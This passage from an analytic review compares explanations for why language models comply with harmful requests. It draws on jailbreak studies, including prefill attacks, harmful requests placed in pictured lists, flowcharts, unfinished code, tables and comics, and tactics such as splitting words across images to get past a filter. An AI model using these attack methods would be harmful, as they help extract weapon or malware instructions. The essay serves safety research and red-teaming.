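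Real models give the next token a lower probability than the proof requires. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, this probability rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. Lyu and colleagues therefore treat the measurement as support for a weaker version of their assumption. On their account, training stays shallow because models tend to continue what has begun. If so, the first-words view follows partly from the coherence view's main idea, and the two differ mostly over what happens later in the answer.

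*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another reason. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive training signal from many terms of the loss, whereas a late token receives it only from its own. This would apply to any training on text, so it does not explain why refusals in particular should be shallow.

Training can also make safety depend on tokens later in the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still treats shallow alignment as an established fact, describes a model that learned to assess a request before making a decision. The model diverged from an unaligned version throughout the assessment, most strongly near the token that states the decision, and less after that. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the change, so the reply still depended on these later tokens.

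### A flat chance of refusing

Suppose that a harmful answer is past its opening, and that the model now has the same small chance of turning to a refusal at every token. If that chance is 0.1%, the model completes a 200-token answer

0.999^200 ≈ 82%

of the time. It completes a 400-token answer 67% of the time and a 1,000-token answer 37% of the time. Only length matters in this calculation. A table, a numbered list and one run-on sentence of 200 tokens all have the same 82%.

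The example for the coherence view gave the model a 50% chance of refusing at each full stop. If we add that chance here and split the same 200 tokens into five sentences, the model reaches the end only about 5% of the time. The two views' predictions therefore differ most for harmful answers written in ordinary sentences.

The Llama 2 figures allow a rough check on the flat rate. If the chance of refusing were 0.1% at every token after the fifth, supplying 10 tokens instead of 5 would raise the success rate by a factor of only 1.005, because the model would have five fewer tokens at which to refuse. The actual factor was 1.22. Supplying 40 tokens instead of 20 would raise the success rate by a factor of 1.02, which is about what happened, although a change that small is within the margin of error. The chance of refusing seems to have been much higher just after the opening and to have fallen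 quickly. The supplied text also became more explicit as it grew, so position may not be the only reason for the drop.

### Fifty open-weight models

The largest recent test of prefilling is the February 2026 study by Struppek and colleagues, who tried their 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models from six developers. Their main test set has 179 clearly harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They count a kind of prefill as successful on a request if any of its five variants works, and report two rates:

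best = max_a (1/|R|) Σ_r S(r, a)

any = (1/|R|) Σ_r max_a S(r, a)

R is the set of requests, and S(r, a) is 1 if prefill kind a succeeds on request r and 0 if it fails. Suppose there are four requests, and one kind of prefill succeeds on the first two while another succeeds only on the third. The best-strategy rate is 50%, because the better kind works on two of the four requests. The any-strategy rate is 75%, because at least one of the two kinds works on each of the first three. An attacker who already knows which kind works best on a model would achieve the best-strategy rate, and one who tries every kind on each request would achieve the any-strategy rate.

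For the control without prefills, the researchers split the 115 replies to each request into 23 groups of five and calculated the same two rates:

| Model | Best, no prefill | Best, prefill | Any, no prefill | Any, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.9% | 81.6% | 65.9% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
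| Qwen3-2507 Thinking 235B | 1.1% | 43.0% | 1.7% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |

Qwen3-Next Instruct is the clearest case for the first-words view. Without a prefill, 93% of the requests produced no harmful answer in 115 attempts. With the right kind of prefill, five attempts were enough to get a harmful answer to 87% of them. The model already had the knowledge to answer, and its refusals depended heavily on writing its own opening.

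The rates for the two "Thinking" models are lower partly because both judge models had to agree. The best-strategy rate for Qwen3-Next Thinking was 87.7% under one judge and 97.2% under the other, but the judges agreed on only 32.4%.

Larger models were not generally safer. The Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all had any-strategy rates between 90% and 98%. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, the rate rose with size, from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 77.7% at 30 billion and 84.4% at 235 billion. A larger model may write more useful answers, which are more likely to pass the 0.8 threshold for harm. Struppek and colleagues conclude that training data and methods matter more than the number of parameters.

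### Harmful reasoning followed by a refusal

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before its final answer, so its output has two openings. Struppek and colleagues mostly placed their prefills at the start of the reasoning. When an attack succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2 Thinking or the Qwen3 models, nearly all the harmful content was typically in the reasoning, often as orderly steps or working code, and the final answer was often a refusal.

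They count these cases as successes, since the harmful text exists whatever comes after it. The first-words view can explain the late refusal, because the final answer has its own opening that nobody has prefilled, and safety training acts there as usual. The coherence view also predicts a late refusal, because the end of the reasoning is an obvious break, so this pattern isn't evidence for one view over the other.

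Models can also do this without a prefill. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3 8B set out ways to get round a drug test in its reasoning and then declined to help. Across the paper's dataset, 46% of the reasoning texts and 45% of the final answers were unsafe, but these are not rates for ordinary models, because half of the models used to produce the dataset had their safeguards deliberately removed.

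Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, give a better idea of how common this pattern is. They gave each of 15 reasoning models 41,000 prompts and measured how often severely unsafe reasoning was followed by an answer that was not severely unsafe. This happened in 0.02% of cases for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.06% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.05% for the worst model, a small one trained for mathematics. Many of the prompts were fairly mild, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for 179 requests about weapons. Still, the pattern is rare enough in normal use that the prefills must have caused most of the cases that Struppek and colleagues saw.

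A model can also lose its tendency to refuse before the final answer begins. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked the internal signs of refusal through the reasoning of several models with incomplete safety training. The signs stayed strong through the reasoning, then dropped sharply over the fixed tokens that close it. The first-words view does not predict this, because the final answer had no words yet. The study attributes the drop mainly to a set of attention heads that suppress refusal.

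OpenAI's GPT-OSS models resisted prefills in their reasoning much better than the other models did. The any-strategy rate was 25% for the 120-billion-parameter version and 26% for the 20-billion one. The larger model usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. But when the researchers placed prefills in the final answer and the model did no reasoning first, the any-strategy rate was at least 99% for both versions.

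The difference probably comes from training. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi explain in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) that OpenAI taught GPT-OSS to recall safety rules and reason about them before it answers. They compared GPT-OSS-20B with a small Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and had no documented separate safety training. For each model, they chose 32 requests where whether it refused varied with its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after successive sentences and had the model write the rest ten times from each point.

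The Llama model largely settled the outcome early in its reasoning, often after one sentence, while GPT-OSS-20B settled it gradually. A prefill that replaces only the first words should do less damage to a model like GPT-OSS-20B, because most of the decision comes later. The two models also differ in size, so training may not fully explain the difference.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are more doubtful that reasoning contributes much. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and three other reasoning models on thousands of harmful and harmless requests. When they fixed the first 20% of the reasoning and had a model answer the same request repeatedly, it nearly always made the same decision about whether to refuse. This seems to conflict with the gradual pattern in GPT-OSS-20B, but Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately picked requests on which the reasoning made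 a difference, and for most requests it doesn't.

Ri and colleagues could also predict whether a model would refuse from its internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, their predictor ranked the two correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. Predictions based on the first word itself were little or no better than guessing. The signal in the internal state was weak while the model read the request and rose sharply just before it began to write.

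This result changes the first-words view, because the first words of an ordinary answer now seem to express a decision that the model has largely reached before writing anything. A prefill can then work by overriding a correct decision to refuse.

### Why some openings work better than others

If a prefill works only by taking up the positions where refusals normally begin, any opening of the same length that isn't a refusal should work about equally well. Struppek and colleagues found large differences. They averaged the success of each kind of prefill over six large recent models:

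- A generic agreement to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests.
- An agreement that named the topic succeeded on 47.1%.
- An announcement that a set of instructions on the topic would follow succeeded on 67.3%.

All three openings take the place of a refusal, yet the third worked more than three times as often as the first. This difference is the main objection to the view that refusal depends only on the first words of the answer. Length cannot explain the ranking, because in the published examples the announcement is no longer than the agreement that names the topic.

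People who hold this view can reply that more specific openings signal compliance more strongly. After a general offer of help, a model can easily offer something harmless instead, or add that it can't help with this request. Both are much harder after an opening that announces instructions on a named topic. On this reading, safety training has an effect until the text settles whether the answer will comply, and a generic agreement doesn't settle that.

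The reply is plausible, but it makes the view harder to distinguish from the coherence view, whose central idea is also that refusal depends on how far the existing text commits the model to continuing. The reply also needs a measure of how strongly an opening signals compliance that does not depend on how well the attack works. Without one, it will fit any ranking of openings by attack success. One candidate is the probability that a pretrained model gives to a refusal after each opening.

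Another part of the difference may be unrelated to refusals. Struppek and colleagues also tested pretrained Qwen3 models, which had no refusal training. The best kind of prefill still raised the best-strategy rate of the 14-billion-parameter version from 33.5% to 89.4%. A pretrained model often drifts away from the question, and an opening that names the topic and announces instructions probably keeps it on the task. The same effect would make specific openings look better than generic ones in chat models too.

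Openings in the form of unfinished code were comparatively unsuccessful at getting models to answer harmful requests, although they name the topic and start on the instructions. This fits the claim that shape adds little, and counts somewhat against the view that an unfinished structure is dangerous in itself, since code is about as rigid a structure as a model has to complete. But code openings also lowered the Qwen3-Next models' scores on harmless mathematics problems, as did openings with reversed or broken-up words. Code openings may therefore disrupt answers in general, in which case their low success is weak evidence about refusal.

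Small changes in wording can matter as much as the kind of opening. Yamaguchi and colleagues started the small Llama model's reasoning with sentences on the same topic with almost the same wording, and sampled 15 continuations of each. The average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 after one sentence and 0.00 after another. The two differed mainly in whether they mentioned that someone was asking. A second model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 gave similar results, with scores of 1.00 and 0.13. The opening sentence strongly affected compliance, which fits the first-words view, but the difference came from the sentences' content, since both filled the same positions.

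A further test separates the effect of an answer's first words from that of the text just before the next token. Lyu and colleagues started the answer with a genuine refusal, cut it off at a random point, added a short harmful passage and had the model continue. In a version of Llama 2 7B Chat with extra refusal training, this worked about as well as an ordinary prefill, which puts the harmful passage at the very beginning. It should have worked much less well if safe first words protected the rest of the answer. A 25-token passage succeeded 76.6% of the time after the start of a refusal and 75.3% at the very beginning. With 100 tokens, the figures were 85.8% and 84.3%.

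The result is consistent with the claim that safety training changes little beyond the opening of an answer, since a model that behaves like its pretrained version at later positions will continue whatever text is already there. It also shows that a safe opening is not enough to keep an answer safe, because in these tests a refusal at the start gave no measurable protection once harmful text had followed it.

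## The view that models miss harm in unfamiliar formats

The coherence and first-words views both allow for a model that detects harm and keeps writing. The recognition view, which grew out of Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization, holds that the model doesn't recognize the harm. Its safety training consisted mostly of plain requests in ordinary sentences, so it may understand a harmful request presented as code, a table or a picture without connecting it to anything it learned to refuse.

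If this view is right, models miss the harm in a half-finished table mainly because it is a table. They should miss it about as often in a complete table, and safety training that includes tables should help whether or not those tables have empty rows.

A format can also be too strange to work, since a model has to understand a request before it can comply. If u is the chance that the model understands the request, and r is the chance that it refuses once it has understood, it complies with probability

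u · (1 − r).

In a hypothetical example, a model understands every plain harmful request and refuses 95% of them, so it complies with 5%. In an unfamiliar format, it understands 90% of requests but refuses only 30% of those it understands, so it complies with 63% of all requests. In a very obscure format, it understands 30% and refuses 10% of those, so it complies with 27%. A more capable model that understood 90% of the obscure requests and refused them at the same rate would comply with 81%.

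Many attacks also disguise the request, which is different from leaving a gap. A puzzle that spells "pancakes" in symbols and asks for the recipe hides its subject but has no gap, unlike the recipe table, which has a gap and an obvious subject. If disguising requests makes attacks succeed more often, that supports the recognition view, but it isn't evidence that models are pulled towards completing documents. When the harmful words are in plain sight, a model that complies must have either failed to connect them with refusal or continued despite them.

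### Numbered lists in pictures

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) tested six now-outdated open-weight models that accept images. Each picture showed a harmful topic as the title of a numbered list with empty items, and a neutral text prompt asked the model to fill them in. The harmful words were clearly visible. The models gave prohibited answers to 44.8% of 500 questions asked as text and to 82.5% of the pictured lists. A question counted as answered if any of five attempts produced a prohibited answer, and people checked the answers.

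The rate for text is high partly because the set includes requests for expert advice, which the models often gave. On the other seven topics, the rate for a version of MiniGPT4 built on Llama 2 rose from 5.1% to 76.9%.

The attack combines a picture with an empty list. To separate them, Gong and colleagues tried several versions of 50 questions on three of the models:

| What the model received | LLaVA | MiniGPT4 | CogVLM |
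|---|---|---|---|
| Question as text | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Empty list with instruction, all as text | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Question as a picture, no list | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Empty list as a picture, no instruction | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| Empty list as a picture, with instruction | 92% | 90% | 82% |

Moving the same list from text into a picture raised the attack's success rate by 32 to 82 percentage points, as the recognition view predicts. But on two of the three models, a picture of the question without a list succeeded less often than plain text. If those two models simply missed harm in pictures, the picture of the question should have worked too. The success rate was high only when the picture showed a list and the model was told to fill it in.

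CogVLM's 0% for the text list may reflect confusion rather than caution, because the model handled text without an image badly and often replied that the image contained no answer. The instruction also asked for about 100 words per item, which the pictured question did not.

In another test, the researchers told the models to check pictures for harmful text and to refuse if they found any. The attack's success rate fell from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, but stayed at 92% on LLaVA. Simply failing to look for harm in the picture therefore explains little of the result, at least for models this weak.

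OpenAI's GPT-4V gave prohibited answers to 34% of the pictured lists and 18% of the plain questions. GPT-4o gave them to 48% and 28%. For these two models, Gong and colleagues also split the harmful words across several pictures, to get past a separate tool that OpenAI said it used to read text in images and look for harmful content. This raised the rates to 70% for GPT-4V and 62% for GPT-4o. The increase may therefore reflect a weakness in that tool more than in the models' own training.

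The original attack soon became much less effective. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) repeated it with 50 requests in *FC-Attack*. It succeeded on 2% of them with GPT-4o and on none with GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but still worked on 62% with the open-weight model LLaVA-NeXT. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the size of the drop for GPT-4o is uncertain.

### Flowcharts and picture puzzles

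Zhang and colleagues developed a related attack that uses flowcharts. Each chart laid out a harmful activity in readable steps, and the model had to supply the details. This leaves less of a gap than an empty item does, since every step already has some text.

The researchers drew each chart in three layouts and counted the attack as successful on a request if any layout worked. It succeeded on 90% to 94% of requests with Gemini 1.5 Flash and three open-weight models, but on 30% with GPT-4o, 10% with GPT-4o mini and 4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers suggest that the more resistant models had newer safety training for images, but they could not check this without access to the training data. If they are right, the result fits the recognition view, which predicts that training that covers a format should teach models to recognize harm in it.

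Charts with a single step still worked on 86% of requests to Gemini. One step gives a model hardly any pattern to imitate, so the attack does not seem to depend on a series of harmful examples the way many-shot prompts do.

Changing the typeface raised the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 4% to 28%. The words and the task stayed the same, so neither the coherence view nor the first-words view explains this well. The result suggests the model's refusals depended on how the text looked, although the increase came from only about a dozen additional requests.

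A model can also be harder to attack through a format it reads poorly. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025), a report on a competition to attack models that accept images, describes a team that hid harmful questions inside tasks about reading tables and flowcharts. The team did badly in the first phase and thought this was because it had put too much of the attack into the image, where the models understood text less well than in the prompt.

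More recently, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*. They note that attacks that simply put harmful text into an image are becoming less effective on leading models. Their own attacks disguise the request and don't give the model a list or form to complete.

One attack requires the model to decode a message written in pictorial symbols. Researchers compared it with an equivalent code made of nonsense words, using similar instructions and five attempts per request. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the picture version succeeded 40.9% of the time and the text version 10.7%. Both versions hid the harmful words, so disguise alone cannot explain the difference. Safety training seems to have carried over better to coded text than to coded pictures.

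### Code with a part missing

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *CodeAttack*, kept the gap the same and varied how readable the request was. They gave eight models, all now obsolete, Python code with a list for the model to fill. The code contained one of 520 harmful requests, either as a readable sentence, split into words, or split up in a way that looked even less like a sentence. Average success rose from 51% to 68% and then 78%, but the models differed a great deal:

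| Model | Readable | Split into words | Split up further |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |

With GPT-4 and Claude 2, unfinished code had a modest effect when the request was readable, and disguise accounted for most of the success. As the invented example would suggest for a weaker model, the success rate with Llama 2 7B rose with mild disguise and fell when the request became too hard to understand. Ren and colleagues found that smaller models tended to mistake the first word of the request for the whole task. GPT-3.5 complied with nearly everything, so disguise could add little.

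The programming language also mattered. With the request still readable and the same kind of gap to fill, translating the code from Python to Go raised the attack's success rate from 24% to 74% on Claude 2 and from 12% to 40% on GPT-4. Go is much rarer than Python in public collections of code, and the recognition view predicts weaker safety in rarer formats. The coherence view gives no obvious reason why an unfinished list should be harder to refuse in Go than in Python.

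Other results from the same study support the coherence view. When Ren and colleagues requested the harmful steps in a code comment instead of providing slots for them, the success rate fell from 92% to 42% on Claude 1, from 24% to 10% on Claude 2 and from 12% to 6% on GPT-4. They reason that slots make the prompt look more like code and less like the text used in safety training. But slots also give the model something to fill, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. Their own explanation combines both ideas, as they suspect that training on code gives models a bias towards completing it that outweighs safety.

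### Written requests and real malicious code

These attacks use code to carry requests on any subject. *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) instead tested requests for malicious software itself, using 473 prompts on 11 models. Some prompts described a program in words. Others supplied real malicious code, visible and readable, and asked the model either to fill in a missing part or to translate the full code into another programming language.

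On average, the models refused 40.4% of the written requests, 15.4% of the completion tasks and 7.3% of the translation tasks. The drop from written requests to completion could support either view, but the translation result helps to separate them. The programs to be translated had no gap to fill, yet the models refused these tasks least often. So the low refusal rate does not depend on a missing part, and probably has more to do with the input being code.

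Translation may also seem less harmful because the user already has the program. Completion may seem less harmful too, since the missing part averaged only 3.8 lines. Chen and colleagues counted any completion as a failure to refuse, even if the new lines were harmless by themselves. Some of the difference between written requests and code may therefore come from how much help each task required.

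They also compared written requests with and without obviously malicious words such as "virus" or "attack". The models refused 60.8% of the requests with such words and 28.4% of those that only described what the program should do. Both groups used ordinary sentences with no gap to fill in, so models can miss harm even in a familiar format. However, the groups contained different requests, and those without malicious words may have been less harmful.

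Chen and colleagues suggest that models are weak on malicious code because the public datasets used for safety training consist almost entirely of ordinary language. They also conclude that models refuse less as code gets longer, but their figures do not establish this. The percentages for the different lengths add up to 100, so they seem to show each length's share of all refusals, which depends on how many prompts of each length there were.

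Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, used the same benchmark to test seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They separated the completion of whole functions from the completion of smaller blocks of code. The results for openly harmful requests were:

| Task | Model did not refuse | Code served the harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program from a description | 49.4% | 42.6% |
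| Complete a function | 75.4% | 64.3% |
| Complete a block within existing code | 96.2% | 74.8% |

The models refused less as the existing code grew and the missing part shrank. This fits the coherence view, since more existing code commits the model more firmly to a continuation. It also fits the recognition view, because more of the prompt is code. The models may also have refused less because, as with *RMCBench*, supplying a few missing lines contributes less to harm than writing a whole program. These explanations cannot be separated using this comparison alone.

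Ouyang and colleagues then made the instruction harmless and moved the description of the malicious purpose to another part of the prompt, where it was still readable. On function completion, the five general models now failed to refuse 94% to 100% of the time, compared with 81% for CodeLlama 13B and 78% for DeepSeek-Coder 7B, two models specialized in code.

When the harmful purpose was in the instruction, the code models were no more cautious than the general models. They refused 81% and 75% of the time, within the general models' range of 56% to 86%. Moving the purpose out of the instruction made the general models much less likely to refuse but hardly affected the code models. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that code models have had special safety training. Since both code models are much smaller than most of the general models, they may also have been worse at following the longer prompt.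 There were only 36 functions, and neither code model refused more than about 6% of the time on blocks of code.

These studies all tested models trained to follow instructions. Many tools that complete code as a programmer types use base models, which have had no such training. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Completion to Editing*, compared the two kinds of model on a security test for code assistants. Base versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-V3 failed 95% to 100% of the time, while the versions with chat and safety training failed 5.5% to 20% of the time. GitHub Copilot, a widely used commercial assistant, failed about 99% of the time.

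A base model has no learned refusals to carry over to code, so its failures are not evidence for the recognition view. The chat versions' results count against a strong form of that view, since their safety training evidently helped with incomplete code. However, the chat models used a different format. They repeated the code they were about to change before writing the replacement, while the base models filled in the missing part directly.

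### Tables and other text structures

In *StructuralSleight*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2024) tested 12 text structures with blank parts, including tables, trees, flowcharts written as text, and data formats such as JSON. They put 520 harmful requests into each structure and tried them on six models of the time, first with the harmful words visible.

This worked 15.7% of the time on average. Much of that came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which complied 67.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for GPT-4 and 0.4% for Claude 3 Opus. Tables were the least effective group, at 11.6%. A plain-text table, the kind closest to the recipe example, worked 69% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but no more than 5% on any other model. Judging errors may account for part of rates this low, because the judge model agreed with human labels only 87.5% of the time on a sample of difficult outputs.

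All 12 structures had blanks, so a blank alone was not enough to make most of these models comply. Unfamiliarity only partly explains the differences between structures. Trees and graphs worked better than tables, which are common on the web, but an ordinary Python class was the most effective, at 29.8%.

Li and colleagues then disguised the harmful words inside the structures, and success rose sharply on every model they tested this way. On Claude 3 Opus, the best result went from 1.7% to 82.3%. For GPT-4o, they also tested a structure and a disguise separately:

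| GPT-4o | Words visible | Words disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 7.5% |
| Structure with blanks | 37.7% | 94.6% |

If the two effects added up, the combination would succeed about 45% of the time. It did far better, so studies that report only the combination don't show how much each part contributed. The 0% comes from a smaller set of 50 requests. The structure in the table was the most effective of the 12 for this model, and the 94.6% is the best result from 24 combinations, the lowest of which was 4%. The structure with visible words leaves the main question open, because it differs from the plain request both in format and in having blanks.

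Even disguised requests may not succeed solely because the model fails to recognize harm. A model usually has to work out the hidden words to answer such a request, and in several sample answers printed by Azulay and colleagues, it writes them out before complying. The harmful subject is then in plain text, but the model is already past the opening of its answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku was when it had spelled out "bomb". Disguise can therefore delay recognition until the model is, on either of the other views, less likely to refuse.

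## Whether the blank itself makes a difference

Suppose someone pastes the recipe table into a chat twice, once with the third row empty and once with "Beat in the eggs" written there, and both times asks for the exact amounts and method for step 3. If the recipe were for something harmful, would the empty row make a model more likely to answer?

On the coherence view, the blank would make a difference, though perhaps only a modest one, because the model can still open its reply with a refusal. On the first-words view, the blank matters only indirectly. A model that fills in a table often starts by copying it, and the copied rows come where a refusal would normally begin. If the replies with and without a blank had to start with the same words, the difference should disappear. On the recognition view, the blank should make no difference.

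### Comics with a part left to write

Tan, Hu and Lee (2026), in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave unfinished stories to 20 models that accept images, six of them commercial and 14 open-weight. Each story came with a three-panel comic. The first two panels introduce a character and a scene, and the last shows an object, such as a book or a phone, with a goal written on it as a short title or instruction. The gap is in the accompanying text, which starts a story and has a placeholder for the model to replace with the character's words or work.

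There were five templates: an article, computer code, an instructional guide, a social media post and a speech. The researchers began with 200 harmful goals and 100 harmless ones, and put each into every template that suited it, which gave 1,167 comics. Half of the harmful goals had a harmless twin on the same sensitive topic. As controls, the models also received each harmful goal as plain text and as words printed across three unrelated meme pictures. The attack success rates for five of the models were:

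| Model | Plain text | Memes | Article | Code | Guide | Post | Speech | Any comic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 3–5.5% | 64% | 26% | 75% | 58% | 69.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 29% | 8–10.5% | 72.5% | 17.5% | 66% | 78.5% | 59% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 3–4.5% | 55.5% | 13% | 38.5% | 53.5% | 11.5% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 4.5% | 2–2.5% | 9% | 2% | 19% | 5.5% | 10% | 31.5% |
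| GPT-5 mini | 8.5% | 3–5% | 1.5% | 4% | 2% | 2.5% | 12% | 18.5% |

The memes drew harmful answers less often than plain text did on four of these models, so putting harmful words in a picture isn't enough to raise the rate. The guide template, by contrast, raised it from 14.5% to 75% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 4.5% to 19% on GPT-5. GPT-5 mini, however, gave fewer harmful answers to four of the five unfinished-story templates than to plain text.

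The low figures for code partly reflect how they were calculated. Only 87 of the comics used code, but nearly all the published rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that the researchers divided by all 200 harmful goals. If so, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 26% means 52 successes from at most 87 comics, a rate of at least about 60%. Code may therefore have worked about as well on that model as the article did. GPT-5's 2% would be four successes, too few for a useful comparison.

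### Five tries against one

The last column counts a goal as a success if any of its comics worked. This gives the comics up to five tries and plain text only one, the kind of comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues warn against. For GPT-5, the average rate over the five templates is about 9%, twice the rate for plain text, while the rate in the last column is seven times the rate for plain text.

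An experiment on three smaller models provides a fairer baseline. Tan and colleagues gave them the reworded goals from the comics with no story at all, and pooled the results over the same five wordings. They also tried the whole story as text, with no picture:

| Model | Plain text, one try | No story, any of five | Story as text, any of five | Comic, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.5% | 43% | 96% | 89% |
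| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 23% | 39% | 65.5% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 5% | 14.5% | 87.5% | 90% |

Even without a story, rewording the goals and allowing more tries raised the rate to between 1.7 and 2.9 times its level for plain text. The comics added another 46 to 76 percentage points to this baseline, so most of the effect comes from them.

Little of the increase depends on the picture. The text version raised the rate more than the comic did on Gemma, and nearly as much on Qwen. On Llama, it produced just over half of the comic's increase, and the picture mattered mainly for social media posts, where it raised the rate from 20% to 68%.

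### What changes besides the gap

Unlike a plain request, the comic prompt gives the model the role of a comic writer, requires it to stay faithful to the words in the picture, and tells a story in which somebody else does the writing. The placeholders also specify what to supply, such as a text of a certain length or a list of steps. Any of these differences could make a model more compliant, even if the prompt had no blank to fill.

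Tan and colleagues found that removing the first or the second panel hardly mattered, with pooled rates between 83.5% and 95% on the same three models. They conclude that the inserted goal and the "completion framing" matter more to the attack than the number of panels. But every version they tested had something to complete, so the experiment can't show that completion contributes anything. They acknowledge elsewhere that they have not separated the effect of completion from the effects of role-play and story, and they propose testing a version with nothing to complete in future work.

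The comics don't hold the opening of the model's answer fixed either. In the sample answer that Tan and colleagues print, the model repeats the story up to the placeholder before filling it in. In effect, it writes its own prefill, so the first-words view and the coherence view explain equally well why it fills the placeholder.

The results for harmless goals suggest that the comics make models more compliant in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 14% of the harmless goals as plain text and none in the guide template, and GPT-5's refusal rate fell from 8% to 3%. These figures are rough because the researchers counted an answer as a refusal if its first sentence contained a phrase from a fixed list. If a model started by copying the story and refused later, the refusal could be missed. The list also includes "Hello!" and "illegal", which can appear in helpful answers.

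### Defenses and judges

Tan and colleagues tried three defenses that do not change the model's parameters. AdaShield adds instructions to check the image and text for harm before answering. Attack-as-Defense combines a similar safety prompt with small changes to the image that make the model more cautious. In self-reflection, the third defense, the model judges whether its answer was harmful and then rewrites it.

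AdaShield and Attack-as-Defense lowered the pooled success rate on most models, with a relative drop of more than 80% on the two largest Qwen3-VL models. The Gemini models remained vulnerable, Gemini 3 Pro Preview most of all. The defenses also increased refusals of harmless goals, by more than 80 percentage points on five open-weight models. Several small models even apologized in response to a comic about how to introduce yourself. This measure is also pooled, so a goal counts as refused if the model refuses any one of its comics, and the rise for a typical comic would be smaller.

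Tan and colleagues describe self-reflection as weaker but nearly free of this cost. Their own figures for the smaller models are more mixed:

| Model | Harmful goals answered | Harmless goals refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 89% to 13.5% | 0% to 54% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 86% to 54% | 13% to 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90% to 68% | 6% to 6% |

On Gemma it was a strong defense with a substantial downside. None of the three defenses removes the gap or gives the model a better way to fill it, so their results provide little evidence about whether the gap matters.

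All the success rates come from a majority vote of three judge models. To check the vote, two annotators labelled each of 2,869 answers, and a third settled disagreements. On harmful goals, excluding refusals, the vote missed 18.3% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. On harmless goals, it missed 42.2% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 23.4% of the harmless ones. The annotators found 45 harmful answers among 1,435 replies to harmless goals, while the vote flagged 352. At that miss rate, the vote would have caught about 26 of the 45, so more than 90% of its flags were false.

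Errors of this size could not produce Gemini 2.5 Flash's rise from 14.5% to 75%, but they could produce a difference of a few points on GPT-5. They may also vary with the format of the answer. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested how judge models react to style. When a model retold answers as stories, the miss rate of HarmBench, one of the three judges in the comic study, rose by 24 percentage points, while bulleted versions made the judges slightly more accurate. If the same happened with the comics, the judges undercounted harmful answers in story form, and the true effect is larger than the published one. The audit doesn't show whether this happened, because its error rates combine all the attack types.

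### Sentences, lists and code

Earlier studies of other formats include a few comparisons that come closer to isolating the gap:

| Format | Without the gap | With the gap | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, five chat models and one pretrained model | 9.2% harmful | 17.5% harmful | An added opening phrase |
| List as text, LLaVA | 32% harmful | 60% harmful | The instruction and the length requested |
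| List as text, CogVLM | 10% harmful | 0% harmful | The same |
| Code, Claude 2 | 10% harmful | 24% harmful | How closely the prompt resembles code |
| Malicious program, 11 models | 7.3% refused | 15.4% refused | The task, which was translation without the gap |

The first four rows show moderate increases and one decrease. The last row, from *RMCBench*, is the only one with a finished artifact of the same kind, and its result goes against the coherence view, although the tasks also differed.

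Kim and colleagues also wrote a cleaner version of the sentence test, in which the only change to each prompt was a comma in place of the question mark. This would come close to isolating the effect of incompleteness, but their main comparison uses the prompts with an added phrase.

More recent models are much better at refusing harmful requests written as unfinished code. In *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Ren and colleagues' CodeAttack prompts on four models. The prompts succeeded on 0.7% of requests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.3% with GPT-5.2, 7% with Gemini 3 Pro and 11% with Grok 4.1. Asking a model to fill in a list inside a piece of code no longer reliably overcomes its training, at least with prompts that have been public since 2024.

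### Forms and multiple-choice questions

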